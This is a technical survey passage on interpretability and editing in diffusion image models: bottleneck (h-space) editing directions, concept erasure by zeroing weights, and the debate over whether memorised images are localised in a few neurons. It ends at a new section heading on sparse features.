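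A diffusion model with a deterministic sampler can run in reverse to turn a photograph into a starting noise, then regenerate the photograph almost exactly from that noise. Vector arithmetic works poorly on the starting noise, even though it seems the natural counterpart of a GAN's z. *Isometric Representation Learning for Disentangled Latent Space of Diffusion Models* shows a path between the starting noises of two faces along which the gender of the generated person changes abruptly. *An Edit Friendly DDPM Noise Space* (2024) likewise finds that the noise maps of the stochastic sampler lack a convenient structure for editing. The noise also has as many dimensions as the image, whereas a GAN's z is much smaller. In *Discovering Interpretable Directions in the Semantic Latent Space of Diffusion Models*, Haas, Huberman-Spiegelglas and colleagues (2023) computed a "smile" direction by averaging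 differences between example images. They needed only a few labelled examples with bottleneck activations, but more than 200 with the starting noise for a similar result.

### Shifting only the clean prediction

The use of the bottleneck goes back to Kwon, Jeong and Uh (2022), in *Diffusion Models Already Have a Semantic Latent Space*. They first considered a simpler idea, which was to leave the starting noise alone and shift the network's noise estimate ε̂ at every step. This changes almost nothing, and the reason becomes clear when the sampler's update is split into two terms:

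xᵢ₊₁ = (xᵢ − σᵢ · ε̂) + σᵢ₊₁ · ε̂.

The bracket is the clean prediction. The second term puts back the amount of noise that belongs to the next level, and Kwon and colleagues describe it as the direction pointing to the current noisy image. (They scale the image differently, but their formula has the same two terms.) If Δε is added to the estimate in both places, the next image changes by

−σᵢ · Δε + σᵢ₊₁ · Δε = −(σᵢ − σᵢ₊₁) · Δε.

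If Δε is added both inside and outside the bracket, it changes the result of a step from noise level 10 to 8 by 2 · Δε in size, and that of a finer step from 10 to 9.98 by 0.02 · Δε. The two shifts therefore nearly cancel when there are many small steps. If Δε is added only inside the bracket, nothing cancels and the change is 10 · Δε in both cases.

Kwon and colleagues therefore shifted the first term only and called the result the asymmetric reverse process, or Asyrp. They also moved the shift from the noise estimate to the bottleneck. If h stands for the bottleneck activations and Δh for the shift, the update becomes

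xᵢ₊₁ = (xᵢ − σᵢ · ε̂(h + Δh)) + σᵢ₊₁ · ε̂(h).

This requires two runs of the denoiser per step, one with the shift and one without.

The cancellation argument only shows that the change at a single step is small, but small changes in a consistent direction can add up over hundreds of steps. Haas and colleagues tested this by shifting the bottleneck in both terms, and they still obtained edits. After they adjusted the strength, the results looked very similar to those of the asymmetric process. So the asymmetry amplifies an edit but isn't necessary for one, and without it each step needs only one run of the U-Net.

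The choice of layer mattered more. In a model that produces images of 256 by 256 pixels, the bottleneck has 512 channels on an 8 by 8 grid, or 32,768 numbers. Kwon and colleagues trained shifts for the other layers too. Shifts in the first six layers produced almost no visible change. Shifts in the layers directly before and after the bottleneck worked only with careful tuning, and shifts in layers further on left severe artifacts.

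### How the shift behaves

To find a Δh for a given attribute, such as smiling, Kwon and colleagues used CLIP, a model that represents images and texts in a common space. In that space, they compared the change from the original clean prediction to the shifted one with the change from the text "face" to "smiling face". Training made the two changes point the same way while penalising large differences between the images. They kept the diffusion model frozen and trained a small network to compute Δh from h and the current step, using 1,000 images and about 20 minutes on three graphics cards.

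The shift applies only during the early steps, which Kwon and colleagues call the editing interval. To set its length, they compared the original image with the clean prediction at each step using LPIPS, a learned measure of how different two images look. They found by trial that stopping at an LPIPS distance of 0.33 gave the shortest interval that still allowed clear changes. For each edit they multiplied 0.33 by the CLIP similarity of the two descriptions, which lowers the stopping distance so that bigger changes get more steps. Adding a smile takes roughly the first 49 percent of the steps, and turning a photograph into a self-portrait by Frida Kahlo takes 68 percent. Shorter intervals left the change incomplete, and much longer ones degraded the image. After the interval the sampler runs normally, except that it adds some fresh noise near the end to improve fine detail.

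Kwon and colleagues then checked whether the bottleneck has the properties that make a GAN's latent space useful:

- **Transfer between images.** A shift that they optimised for one face made other faces smile too. A shift of the noise estimate, optimised in the same way, distorted the other faces. The average of the shifts for 20 images worked almost as well as a shift computed for each image.
- **Linearity.** Doubling or halving the shift strengthened or weakened the smile. Reversing its sign worked as well, although training had included no negative shifts. Adding the shifts for two attributes changed both.
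- **Consistency across steps.** Averaging the shift over the whole editing interval, so that every step received the same Δh, gave nearly identical results for ordinary face edits. For edits that took the image outside the training data, such as the style of Pixar films, the differences were more noticeable. The shift for a single step also moved further from the average as denoising went on.

The evidence for all three properties is example images, so it is hard to judge how often they fail. The quantitative tests measure the quality of the edits. In a study with 80 participants, 95 percent of overall judgements on ordinary face edits favoured Asyrp over DiffusionCLIP, a method that retrains the whole model for each attribute. The figure was 77 percent for churches and 63 percent for face edits outside the training data. Asyrp also scored higher on agreement with the text, but that score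 was computed with CLIP, which had also guided the training. DiffusionCLIP preserved the layout of the faces better, which Kwon and colleagues explain by saying that it mostly changes texture and colour.

### Finding directions without training an editor

If the bottleneck is roughly linear, it should be possible to find useful shifts without a text description or a trained network. Haas and colleagues generated many faces and recorded the bottleneck activations at every step. For each step, they computed the principal components, the directions along which the activations vary most. They then joined the first components of all steps into one direction, the second components into another, and so on. Several of these directions controlled pose, gender, age or smiling. Shifts of the same size in random directions changed the image only slightly, and larger ones ruined it.

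Principal components summarise many images, so they tend to capture global changes. For smaller edits, Haas and colleagues looked at a single image and asked which shift at the bottleneck changes the denoiser's output most. For a small shift v, the output changes by approximately J · v, where

J = ∂ε̂/∂h

is the Jacobian, the matrix of derivatives of every output value with respect to every bottleneck value. The shift of length 1 with the largest effect is the first right singular vector of J. The second singular vector has the largest effect among shifts at right angles to the first, and so on. The full matrix would have more than six billion entries for these models, but an iterative method finds the leading vectors without storing it. The resulting directions opened and closed eyes or raised eyebrows. Although each came from one face, it had a similar effect on others. A mask over the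 output restricts the search to directions that affect a chosen region.

The third method in the paper needs labels but no training of its own. An existing classifier sorts generated faces by an attribute, and the direction is the average difference between the highest-scoring and lowest-scoring faces. These directions pick up whatever tends to accompany the attribute. In a test with CLIP as the judge, the glasses direction changed the score for glasses by 0.32 and the score for age by 0.68. Haas and colleagues corrected this by projection. For two directions v₁ and v₂, the corrected direction is

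v₁ − (⟨v₁, v₂⟩ / ‖v₂‖²) · v₂,

which removes from v₁ the part that lies along v₂. With the other four attributes projected out, the glasses direction changed glasses by 0.38 and age by only 0.13. But its effect on the score for wearing a hat grew from 0.14 to 0.36, so the correction partly replaced one side effect with another.

Park, Kwon and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding the Latent Space of Diffusion Models*, used the bottleneck to find directions in the noisy image itself. Plain distance between two noisy images says little about how different their content is. They therefore measured a small change v of the noisy image x by how much it moves the bottleneck:

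‖v‖² = vᵀJᵀJv, with J = ∂h/∂x.

This is a pullback metric, which carries a measure of distance from one space back to another. It assumes that ordinary distance is meaningful at the bottleneck, an assumption Park and colleagues based on the linearity that Kwon and colleagues had observed. The singular vectors of J are the changes to the noisy image that move the bottleneck most. Applying one such change at a single step was enough to edit the finished image. At the first step, it altered coarse attributes such as age or species, and after 40 percent of the schedule it altered finer ones such as nose colour or facial expression.

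Park and colleagues also used this method to measure how far directions carry over between images and steps. They took the 50 leading directions at the bottleneck for each of 15 samples and computed the angles between the resulting subspaces. The subspaces of different samples were most alike at the first step and became less alike as the noise fell. Likewise, a direction from one image worked on others at the first step but gave unsatisfactory results after 40 percent of the schedule. Subspaces at different steps resembled each other in a model trained on faces but were much less alike in one trained on ImageNet, which has a thousand classes. The consistency that Kwon and colleagues reported is therefore partly due to training on faces.

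Pullback metrics are less reliable when computed through the whole sampler instead of only up to the bottleneck. *The Spacetime of Diffusion Models*, by Karczewski, Heinonen and colleagues, proves that when the sampler is deterministic, the shortest paths under such a metric are always straight lines between images. These lines contain no information about which images are plausible. The proof concerns a different map from the one Park and colleagues used, so it does not invalidate their edits.

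### Keeping an edit in one place

A direction that changes the mouth most may also change the cheeks. Kouzelis, Plitsis and colleagues (2024), in *Enabling Local Editing in Diffusion Models by Joint and Individual Component Analysis*, addressed this by dividing a face into regions and computing the Jacobian for each one. They then approximated each region's Jacobian as a sum,

J⁽ⁱ⁾ ≈ C⁽ⁱ⁾ + A⁽ⁱ⁾.

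The joint parts C⁽ⁱ⁾ of all regions share the same set of bottleneck directions, and each individual part A⁽ⁱ⁾ uses only directions at right angles to that set. Joint directions produce changes across the face, such as in gender, while individual directions should affect only one region. Kouzelis and colleagues allowed 30 joint directions and five individual ones per region. With fewer joint directions, an edit meant to open the eyes also changed the mouth and a hairband.

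To measure locality on 5,000 photographs of faces, they divided the amount of change outside the target region by the amount inside it, so that lower values are better:

| Method | Close eyes | Smile | Red lips | Gaze |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asyrp | 3.95 | 4.32 | 3.75 | 6.04 |
| Haas and colleagues | 5.18 | 4.30 | 6.61 | 4.05 |
| Regional Jacobian only | 3.66 | 3.62 | 4.32 | 3.53 |
| Joint and individual parts | 2.87 | 2.73 | 3.26 | 3.07 |

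The split reduced the ratio for every edit, but all the values are still well above 1, so more change fell outside the target region than inside it. This is partly because a mouth covers only a small part of the picture, and faint changes over a large area add up. Still, the edits are "local" only relative to other methods, and the rest of the image does not stay exactly the same. Asyrp also preserved the person's identity less well than the examples of Kwon and colleagues suggest. For the closed-eyes edit, a face-recognition model scored the similarity between Asyrp's results and the original person at 0.40, compared with about 0.70 for the other methods.

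### A direction is not a unit

These experiments resemble the ablation and insertion of units in GANs, but they show something different about the network. A unit at the bottleneck is one channel, with 64 values on the 8 by 8 grid, whereas a direction can change all 32,768 bottleneck values by different amounts, at up to several hundred denoising steps. When a direction produces a smile, the layers after the bottleneck evidently turn that combined change into a smile. This does not show that any particular channel represents smiling, or that the model ordinarily uses the same combination when it generates a smiling face.

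In one test, Kwon and colleagues added random shifts to the bottleneck, some as long as the smile shift and others three times as long. The faces stayed realistic, and the larger shifts changed them in various recognisable ways. The layers after the bottleneck seem to turn many kinds of disturbance into plausible faces. If so, many different shifts could produce a smile, and finding one with a CLIP-guided search is weak evidence about how the model itself computes smiles.

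Swapping real activations is a better test because it introduces no artificial values. Haas and colleagues generated two faces and exchanged their bottleneck activations at all steps, while keeping each face's starting noise and any noise added later. High-level attributes such as gender moved with the activations, but the backgrounds did not. *Training-free Content Injection using h-space in Diffusion Models* (Jeong, Kwon and Uh, 2024) uses a similar operation to put the content of one image into another. The swap is good evidence that the layer as a whole carries these attributes, but it replaces all 512 channels at once, so it cannot identify which channels are responsible. Linking an editing direction to specific units would require another experiment, which would apply the direction only to the channels it changes most and measure how much of the edit remains.

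The unchanged backgrounds also show the clearest difference from a GAN, whose vector z determines the whole image. The bottleneck activations don't, because skip connections bypass them. Haas and colleagues state that, with a deterministic sampler, the edited image depends on both the starting noise and the shift in these activations. Kwon and colleagues found that their edits mostly affect the main object and seldom change the overall style or objects at the edge.

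### Beyond faces

Faces suit this kind of editing unusually well because the standard datasets centre every face and keep it upright, so a mouth nearly always falls on the same few positions of the grid. A fixed shift at those positions can then have the same effect in every image. When Haas and colleagues applied their unsupervised methods to models of churches and bedrooms, the directions still changed the pictures but were harder to interpret. Kwon and colleagues made some edits with an ImageNet model, such as turning an orange into an apple, but only after collecting similar pictures to train on. A single orange, a pile of oranges and a sliced orange each had different bottleneck activations, so no single shift worked for all three.

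In text-to-image models, the prompt also influences the editing directions. Park and colleagues found that similar prompts lead to similar directions in Stable Diffusion, and that the prompt matters less after roughly the first 30 percent of the schedule. With the prompt "lion", all the leading directions made the picture more lion-like. But some directions changed the image abruptly, which doesn't fit well with the idea of a smooth, linear space.

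Researchers still use the bottleneck in models that have one. *GeoNaviDiff* (2026) builds on the asymmetric process and its division of the schedule into intervals. *Through Van Gogh's Eyes* (2026) applies the idea to artistic style in a latent diffusion model. Paintings by different artists formed separate clusters at the bottleneck at all four noise levels tested, so the layer contains information about style, even though the 2022 edits rarely changed style.

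### Transformers and long skip connections

Standard diffusion transformers have no bottleneck, so no layer stands out as the place to edit. Park and colleagues asked whether any transformer layer has the near-linear structure their method requires. A natural candidate is the middle of U-ViT, a diffusion transformer with long skip connections between its first and second halves. U-ViT does not reduce resolution, but information can bypass its middle layers just as it bypasses the bottleneck of a U-Net.

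*Why DiT Models Underperform as Representation Learners without Long Skip Connections* (Meng, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested how much information about an image these middle layers contain. It compared U-ViT, which has long skip connections, with DiT-XL/2, the large transformer by Peebles and Xie, which has none. Each model's activations were used to find matching points in different images, such as the left ear of two different cats. U-ViT scored 53.53 and DiT-XL/2 scored 44.01, although the two generate images of roughly similar quality.

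U-ViT and DiT-XL/2 differ in other ways too, so Meng and colleagues trained two versions of DiT-XL/2 from scratch on ImageNet. In one of them they connected each layer of the first half to its counterpart in the second. Everything else was the same. Because the connected version also generated better images, they included a copy of it from earlier in training, at which point its image quality was slightly worse than that of the standard version. Higher is better in every row but the first:

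| Test | Standard, 400,000 training steps | With skips, 400,000 | With skips, 100,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Image quality (FID, lower is better) | 20.87 | 14.39 | 21.67 |
| Matching points, no further training | 34.68 | 41.10 | 38.85 |
| Matching points, trained classifier head | 52.62 | 60.68 | 57.36 |
| Matching points, whole model retrained | 64.70 | 65.69 | 64.43 |
| Segmenting horses | 30.35 | 36.32 | 35.24 |
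| Segmenting street scenes | 50.22 | 51.55 | 50.70 |
| Estimating depth | 0.70 | 0.74 | 0.73 |

With equal training, the skip connections helped on every test. The copy from 100,000 steps still beat the standard version on five of the six feature tests, so better image generation can't be the whole explanation. It fell slightly behind on the sixth, where the whole model could be retrained and the original features matter least.

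Meng and colleagues explain the advantage by noting that the denoiser's last layers need both an estimate of the clean image and the noisy input to estimate the noise. In a standard transformer, the middle layers must carry both, and the noise takes up capacity that could otherwise represent the image. Long skip connections let the noise go directly from the early layers to the late ones. Estimates of shared information fit this explanation, since the middle layers shared less information with the noise and more with the clean image when the transformer had these connections.

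Their attempt at a causal test is less convincing. They replaced what the skip connections carry with an artificial signal made of fine image detail plus noise, and varied whether the detail and the noise each belonged to the current image. Every variant did much worse than ordinary skip connections, and one broke down during training. The network seems to have used the artificial signals as a shortcut to reduce its training error without learning useful features. Meng and colleagues conclude that the connections carry both noise and fine detail, but that the experiment can't show which matters more.

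A second explanation for weak transformer features is massive activations, a few values far larger than the rest. Suppressing them raised the point-matching score from 34.68 to 36.32 in the standard version and from 41.10 to 44.55 in the connected one. The gap between the versions did not shrink, which suggests the two problems are largely separate.

If this account is right, it also explains why a U-Net's bottleneck is both useful and incomplete. Skip connections carry much of the other information around the bottleneck, so it can represent mainly the main content of the image. Adding such connections to an existing transformer is difficult, and Meng and colleagues did not manage to do it effectively. They also did not test the MMDiT design, which processes words and patches together. Their tests measure how well other programs can read the features, so they don't show whether adding a fixed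 shift to the middle layers of a transformer with skip connections would edit its images as reliably as it edits faces in a U-Net.

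## Can a concept be removed by switching off neurons?

Edits at the bottleneck change thousands of values at once, so they can't show which parts of the network a concept depends on. Bau and colleagues tested this in GANs by zeroing 20 units and counting the tree pixels that disappeared. Similar experiments on diffusion models began in 2023, but many zero individual weights and call them "neurons". A feed-forward neuron passes its value at each image position to hundreds of output channels through separate weights, so zeroing one weight cuts only one of the neuron's connections.

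In *Pruning for Robust Concept Erasing in Diffusion Models*, Yang, Cao and Xu (2024) compared Stable Diffusion with a version fine-tuned to stop producing a concept, and picked the five channels in each layer whose activity had dropped most. Prompts designed to bring the concept back also reactivated these channels. Yang and colleagues decided against ablating them because one channel may contribute to several concepts, and trained a mask over the weights instead.

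### Choosing weights by activity

Chavhan, Li and Hospedales (2024), in *ConceptPrune*, need no training at all. They work on the 16 feed-forward layers of Stable Diffusion v1.5. Each layer computes a list of neuron values h at every image position and multiplies it by a matrix W to get its outputs, so the weight Wᵢⱼ connects neuron j to output i. The procedure has five steps:

1. Write pairs of prompts with and without the concept, such as "a parachute in a garden" and "a garden".
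2. Run the model for 50 denoising steps on each prompt, with the same starting noise for both, and record the neuron values.
3. At each step, give every weight the score |Wᵢⱼ| · ‖hⱼ‖, where ‖hⱼ‖ is the square root of the summed squares of neuron j's values over all prompts and positions. Compute one score with the concept and one without it.
4. For each output, take the 2 percent of its incoming weights that score highest with the concept. Keep those that score higher with the concept than without it.
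5. Combine the selections from roughly the first ten steps, and permanently zero every weight that appears in any of them.

Both scores compared in step 4 include the same factor |Wᵢⱼ|, so the condition holds whenever neuron j is more active with the concept than without it. Suppose ‖hⱼ‖ is 12 with parachutes and 10 without. Every nonzero weight leaving neuron j then meets the condition, but the method sets to zero only those large enough to rank in the top 2 percent for their output. An increase from 10 to 10.1 would also meet the condition, since the method requires no minimum difference.

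The zeroed weights made up less than 3 percent of the matrices considered, or about 0.12 percent of the whole model. Chavhan and colleagues tested the method on ten ImageNet classes, generating 500 images per class and classifying them with ResNet50, a standard image classifier. On average, ResNet50 recognised the erased class in 1.8 percent of the images generated for it, and the other classes in 80.4 percent of theirs. Out of 4,703 prompts, the number that produced nudity fell from 796 to 47.

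In a reverse test, Chavhan and colleagues zeroed high-scoring weights whose neurons were less active with the words "Van Gogh" than without them. The example images lost their object but kept the painter's style. This suggests that the method separates style from object to some extent, though they give no numbers for this test. They report that erasing English springers, a breed of spaniel, also removed a few related breeds.

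Chavhan and colleagues suggest that ten steps are enough because objects and styles form early. Their experiment doesn't establish this, since the weights selected using the early steps are kept at zero for all 50 steps and in both guidance passes.

### Making a subject appear by zeroing weights

Liu, Feng and colleagues (2023), in *Cones*, borrowed the term "concept neurons" from brain research and used it for weights in the key and value matrices of attention layers. They started from a few photographs of one subject, such as a particular cat, and linked it to a rarely used word. Their loss L is low when the model reproduces the subject from that word and still generates other members of the same category normally. For a weight θ, they computed

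θ · ∂L/∂θ.

If the product of a weight and the gradient of the loss with respect to it is positive, shrinking the weight slightly towards zero lowers the loss. Liu and colleagues zeroed the weights for which this product was clearly positive, about 1.3 percent of the attention weights, and the model then generated the cat. In the layer they examined, the sets for the cat and for a wooden pot shared only 2.42 percent of their weights. Zeroing both sets produced both subjects in one picture.

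Switching off these "concept neurons" makes the subject appear, whereas ConceptPrune switches off neurons to remove a concept. The model can't have stored the cat's appearance in the zeroed weights, because that information came from the photographs. Liu and colleagues put it into the model by choosing which weights to zero. Choosing a mask over millions of weights is itself a form of training, so a mask that has the desired effect is weak evidence about what the selected weights did before.

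### Estimating the effect of every knock-out

ConceptPrune selects weights by their size and activity, without measuring how much the output depends on them. Nguyen, Phan and Doan (2024), in *Unveiling Concept Attribution in Diffusion Models*, estimate that dependence directly, in a method they call component attribution. Let J be a number that measures how well the model generates a concept. Let mᵢ be 0 if weight i has been knocked out (set to zero) and 1 otherwise. They assume that J is approximately linear in these choices:

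J ≈ b + Σ αᵢmᵢ.

The coefficient αᵢ is the amount by which J falls when weight i goes to zero. Earlier work on image classifiers fitted such a model to 100,000 random knock-outs, which would take far too long with a diffusion model. Nguyen and colleagues use the derivative of J instead. If w is the original list of weights and w̃ the list after zeroing the weights in a set S, then to first order

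J(w) − J(w̃) ≈ Σ wᵢ · ∂J/∂wᵢ, summed over S.

Each αᵢ is therefore roughly wᵢ · ∂J/∂wᵢ, so one forward and one backward pass are enough to score all the weights.

To erase a concept, they define J as the average squared difference between the noise estimates with a prompt naming the concept and with an empty prompt. If J fell to zero, the prompt would have no influence, and classifier-free guidance would have nothing to exaggerate. They zeroed the 0.1 percent of weights with the highest scores in the feed-forward layers of Stable Diffusion v1.4. The test was again ResNet50's accuracy on 500 images per class, for the same ten classes. The table gives the results as percentages:

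| Erased class | Target: unedited | Target: ConceptPrune | Target: attribution | Others: unedited | Others: ConceptPrune | Others: attribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| English springer | 93.8 | 1.0 | 1.4 | 76.4 | 62.0 | 71.9 |
| Church | 76.2 | 21.0 | 1.6 | 78.4 | 65.0 | 73.5 |
| Gas pump | 79.0 | 36.8 | 0.2 | 78.1 | 68.3 | 67.7 |
| Parachute | 96.2 | 30.0 | 2.0 | 76.2 | 62.2 | 68.9 |
| Mean of all ten | 78.2 | 13.3 | 1.8 | 78.2 | 66.0 | 71.2 |

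Attribution removed English springers almost completely and lowered the other classes' score by 4.5 points. ConceptPrune left many more churches, gas pumps and parachutes, and on average did more damage to the other classes. However, its results here are much worse than the 1.8 and 80.4 percent that Chavhan and colleagues reported. Nguyen and colleagues reran it on v1.4 instead of v1.5 and had to guess one setting, the number of early steps in which a weight must be selected before it is set to zero. Too strict a setting could explain why more of the target survived, but it should have protected the other classes, which also did worse than reported. Because this discrepancy is unexplained, the table is weak evidence for ranking the two methods.

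Accuracy on the other classes is also a weak test of whether closely related concepts are preserved. The English springer is the only dog among the ten classes, so the test would not detect the loss of related breeds that Chavhan and colleagues noticed, and it would count a picture of a different spaniel as a successful erasure.

The method also works on newer models, though less completely. Nguyen and colleagues zeroed at most 0.03 percent of the weights in SDXL and in the transformer-based Stable Diffusion 3.5. On prompts that tend to produce nudity, a detector's count fell from 748 to 95 for SDXL and from 514 to 157 for Stable Diffusion 3.5.

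### Weights that suppress a concept

Some weights have negative scores, so setting them to zero should raise J. To find these, Nguyen and colleagues switched to a different J, the negative of the ordinary training loss on five photographs of a class, and zeroed the weights with the lowest scores. The share of images that ResNet50 recognised rose from 7.2 to 27.6 percent for cassette players and from 69.0 to 98.2 percent for chain saws, but fell by about three percentage points for the other classes.

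The model draws more recognisable cassette players without these weights, so in a narrow causal sense the weights suppress that concept. It is less clear that suppression is their function. When J = −L, the weights with the lowest wᵢ · ∂J/∂wᵢ are those with the highest wᵢ · ∂L/∂wᵢ, which is essentially the criterion in *Cones*. Removing weights chosen by that criterion also made one particular cat appear, and it would be odd to say that the model had been suppressing that cat. A mask fitted to five photographs may similarly adjust the model towards those photographs.

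### What the first-order score leaves out

The linear model treats the effect of zeroing several weights as the sum of their separate effects. The next term in the expansion shows what this omits:

J(w) − J(w̃) = Σ wᵢ · ∂J/∂wᵢ − ½ Σ wᵢwⱼ · ∂²J/∂wᵢ∂wⱼ + …

The second sum runs over pairs of zeroed weights and includes their interactions, which can be large, as two small examples show. Let a and b be weights that both equal 1.

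- If J = ab, both weights are necessary. Each has a score of 1, so the linear model predicts that zeroing both lowers J by 2. The actual drop is 1.
- If J = a + b − ab, either weight is sufficient. The derivative with respect to a is 1 − b, which is 0, and the same holds for b. Both scores are therefore 0, yet zeroing both weights lowers J from 1 to 0.

The second case is worse for locating a concept because the ranking would miss both weights. Nguyen and colleagues checked their estimate by zeroing 1,000 small random sets of weights, and the predicted changes in J correlated well with the actual ones. But the sets used for erasure consist entirely of weights with extreme scores, which are rare in a random set, so the omitted terms may be much larger for erasure. The mask of Yang and colleagues handles interactions better because gradient descent adjusts all its entries together, as it did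 for the coefficients in the 2018 GAN study.

In another experiment, Nguyen and colleagues found that the effects can be abrupt. Multiplying a weight by 1 + s should change J by about s · wᵢ · ∂J/∂wᵢ, so enlarging weights with negative scores should erase a concept, just as zeroing weights with positive scores does. Doubling the negative-score weights reduced average accuracy on the target classes from about 78 to 3.5 percent. Multiplying them by 1.5, which should have half the effect on J, left accuracy at 78.3 percent. Accuracy need not change in proportion to J, but the jump shows that the effect of a small intervention is a poor predictor of the effect of a larger one.

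### Is the concept stored in the weights that erase it?

Nguyen and colleagues take their results as support for a localisation hypothesis, that a small number of weights hold the knowledge of a concept, but their own experiments give reasons to doubt it. Zeroing positive weights and doubling negative ones removed the target classes about equally well, and both left the other classes at about 70 percent, although the two sets of weights do not overlap. If successful erasure showed where a concept is stored, the concept would have to be stored in both sets.

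The method also works on other layers. Removing high-scoring weights from the self-attention layers, through which image positions exchange information, reduced average accuracy on the target classes to 5.3 percent. It also reduced accuracy on the other classes to 58.0 percent, which suggests that concepts share more weights in these layers. A closed-form edit of the cross-attention weights, which Nguyen and colleagues used as a baseline, reduced accuracy on English springers to 0.1 percent and left accuracy on the other classes at 78.0 percent.

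One explanation for these results may be that generating a springer requires many parts of the network to work together. The prompt has to reach the image, early layers have to respond to it, and later layers have to draw the dog. Damage to any of these steps can stop the springer from appearing, even if the other weights still contain everything needed to draw one. For example, after erasure by attribution, prompts optimised to recover churches still succeeded in 40 to 48 percent of attempts.

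The experiments are evidence only that, for the prompts tested, the model depends on the selected weights to produce the concept and depends on them less to produce other concepts. This is useful for editing, but it doesn't establish where the concept is stored.

### Memorised images and dominant concepts

Ablation can also show whether one behaviour is spread more widely through a network than another. *Dominant vs. Dominated* (Jeong and Lee, 2025) used ablation of attention heads, the parallel parts of an attention layer that each compute their own weights over the words, to compare two failures of Stable Diffusion. In memorisation, the model reproduces a training image almost exactly, whatever the starting noise. In dominance, one concept in the prompt crowds out another. For example, "Neuschwanstein Castle coaster" gives pictures of the castle and hardly ever a coaster.

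To measure dominance, Jeong and Lee had a vision-language model answer five yes-or-no questions about each concept. If C₁ and C₂ are the numbers of "yes" answers for the dominant and the missing concept, the score is

100 · C₁(5 − C₂)/25.

Four "yes" answers for the castle and one for the coaster give a score of 64. Scores above 36 count as dominance.

Jeong and Lee ablated a head by multiplying its query-key scores by 0.00001 before the softmax. All words then receive almost equal weight, so the head still returns an average of their value vectors but no longer selects among them. They tried every head in all 16 cross-attention layers, one at a time, and counted a prompt as fixed if any single ablation worked. In Stable Diffusion 1.4, this fixed 388 of 500 memorised prompts (77.6 percent) and 136 of 300 dominance prompts (45.3 percent). In Stable Diffusion 2.1, it fixed only 36 of the 300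 dominance prompts (12 percent).

They then ablated random pairs and triples of heads within a layer. Ablating larger sets succeeded more often for memorised prompts, but for dominance it mostly ruined the image in version 1.4 and changed little in version 2.1. Jeong and Lee conclude that dominance is distributed over many heads, while memorisation tends to be localised.

The contrast is probably real but smaller than it appears in this summary, since one head was enough to fix nearly half the dominance prompts in version 1.4. The two tasks also differ in difficulty. A memorised prompt is fixed once the picture stops resembling the training image, which many kinds of disturbance could achieve, whereas fixing dominance usually requires the missing object to appear. The experiment with pairs and triples also never combined heads from different layers.

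### The dispute over memorisation neurons

In *Finding NeMo*, Hintersdorf, Struppek and colleagues (2024) made the stronger claim that memorisation often depends on a handful of neurons. These neurons are output channels of the value matrices in cross-attention, so each has one activation per word instead of one per image position. A value vector depends only on the text, so for a given prompt these activations are the same at every denoising step. This avoids the problem of a unit having a different map at each step, although the neurons' effect on the image still builds up over all the steps.

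Hintersdorf and colleagues measured memorisation quickly by running a single denoising step from several starting noises. They subtracted each starting noise from the model's noise estimate and compared the results, which are unusually similar for memorised prompts. They then looked for neurons with unusual activations, beginning with those more than five standard deviations from their mean on ordinary prompts. They lowered this threshold, and added the most active neurons in each layer, until zeroing the whole set brought the similarity down to a normal level. Finally, they switched layers and then single neurons back on, and dropped every unnecessary neuron from the set.

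For prompts that reproduce a training image exactly, the final set had a median of four neurons, and for 28 prompts a single neuron was enough. Zeroing these sets reduced the median similarity to the training image from 0.83 to 0.09, while zeroing random neurons from the same layers reduced it only to 0.80. For prompts that reproduce only part of an image, such as its layout, the median was 21 neurons.

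In *Memorized Images in Diffusion Models share a Subspace that can be Located*, Chavhan, Bohdal and colleagues (2024) applied the ConceptPrune method to memorised prompts. The method selected largely the same feed-forward weights, less than 1 percent of the total, for different groups of ten prompts. They concluded that memorised images share a small region of the network. But they compared the memorised prompts with an empty prompt, so some of the overlap may come from weights that respond to text in general.

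Several of the people behind *Finding NeMo* later challenged both results. Kowalczuk, Hintersdorf and colleagues (2025), in *Finding Dori*, pruned the model with each method and then searched for a new input that would bring the image back. They changed the text embedding (the text encoder's output) by gradient descent for 50 steps. An image counted as memorised if at least one of ten generated pictures closely matched it:

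| Model | Original prompt | Optimised embedding |
|---|---|---|
| Pruned with the NeMo method | 20% | 99% |
| Pruned with the ConceptPrune recipe | 0% | 72% |

Since the search uses the training image, it could put the image into the embedding instead of recovering it from the model. Kowalczuk and colleagues tested this with images that the model had not memorised. Fifty search steps reproduced almost none of them, and reproducing them reliably took more than 500. This is strong evidence that pruning leaves the memorised images in the remaining weights.

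Hintersdorf and colleagues had partly anticipated this. They wrote that the neurons they identified trigger the copying and that other parts of the U-Net carry it out. If so, zeroing the neurons blocks the route from the caption to the image, but an optimised embedding can still reach the image by another route. The short list of neurons can therefore be accurate for the original caption without showing where the image is stored.

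Kowalczuk and colleagues argue that memorisation is not local at all. Starting from 100 random embeddings, they found 100 widely scattered triggers for the same image. The activations these triggers produced differed from one another about as much as activations from prompts for different images. This is unsurprising in the value layers, where activations are a fixed linear function of the embedding. The feed-forward layers are more informative, and the differences there were only slightly smaller than between prompts for different images. The weights selected for pruning also varied with the trigger. With the ConceptPrune recipe, the sets of weights selected for two triggers of the same image had an IoU below 0.6 in most layers.

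Fine-tuning the whole model against such triggers reduced the share of recoverable images to 2 percent without lowering image quality, while fine-tuning with small low-rank adapters failed. Both results are consistent with memorised images being spread through the network. They don't rule out that the images are stored in a small set of weights that both pruning methods missed, because fine-tuning the whole model would change those weights too.

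## Are learned sparse features better units than neurons?

Yang and colleagues chose not to ablate channels because one channel may contribute to several concepts. If this is common, choosing neurons more carefully won't help, because removing any set that erases dogs will also damage whatever else those neurons represent. Xiahou, Qin and colleagues (*Concept Acupuncturist*, 2026) suspect that this is why erasure methods such as ConceptPrune often lower image quality. The alternative is to work with sparse features, each a direction that combines many activations.

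### More concepts than neurons

Suppose a layer has two neurons but has to represent three concepts. It can give each concept its own direction, 120 degrees apart: (1, 0) for dogs, (−0.5, 0.87) for trees and (−0.5, −0.87) for doors. The first neuron responds to all three concepts, and the second is positive for trees and negative for doors, so only the directions correspond to single concepts. When only a dog is present, the activation measures 1 along the dog direction and −0.5 along the other two, and a threshold at zero removes the negative values. When a dog and a tree appear together, their vectors sum to (0.5, 0.87), and the measurements along the dog and tree directions both fall to about 0.5. Because concepts interfere in this way, the arrangement works best when few of them occur at once.

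In superposition, a network represents more concepts than it has neurons by assigning them directions that are nearly perpendicular. This becomes much more efficient in larger layers. *One-Step is Enough* (Surkov, Wendler and colleagues, 2024) cites a theorem that a space of d dimensions has room for at least exp(dε²/8) unit vectors whose dot products do not exceed ε. For the 1,280 channels of the layers studied in the paper and ε = 0.3, that is about 1.8 million directions. The theorem does not show that a trained network uses this capacity.

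### Training on what a block adds

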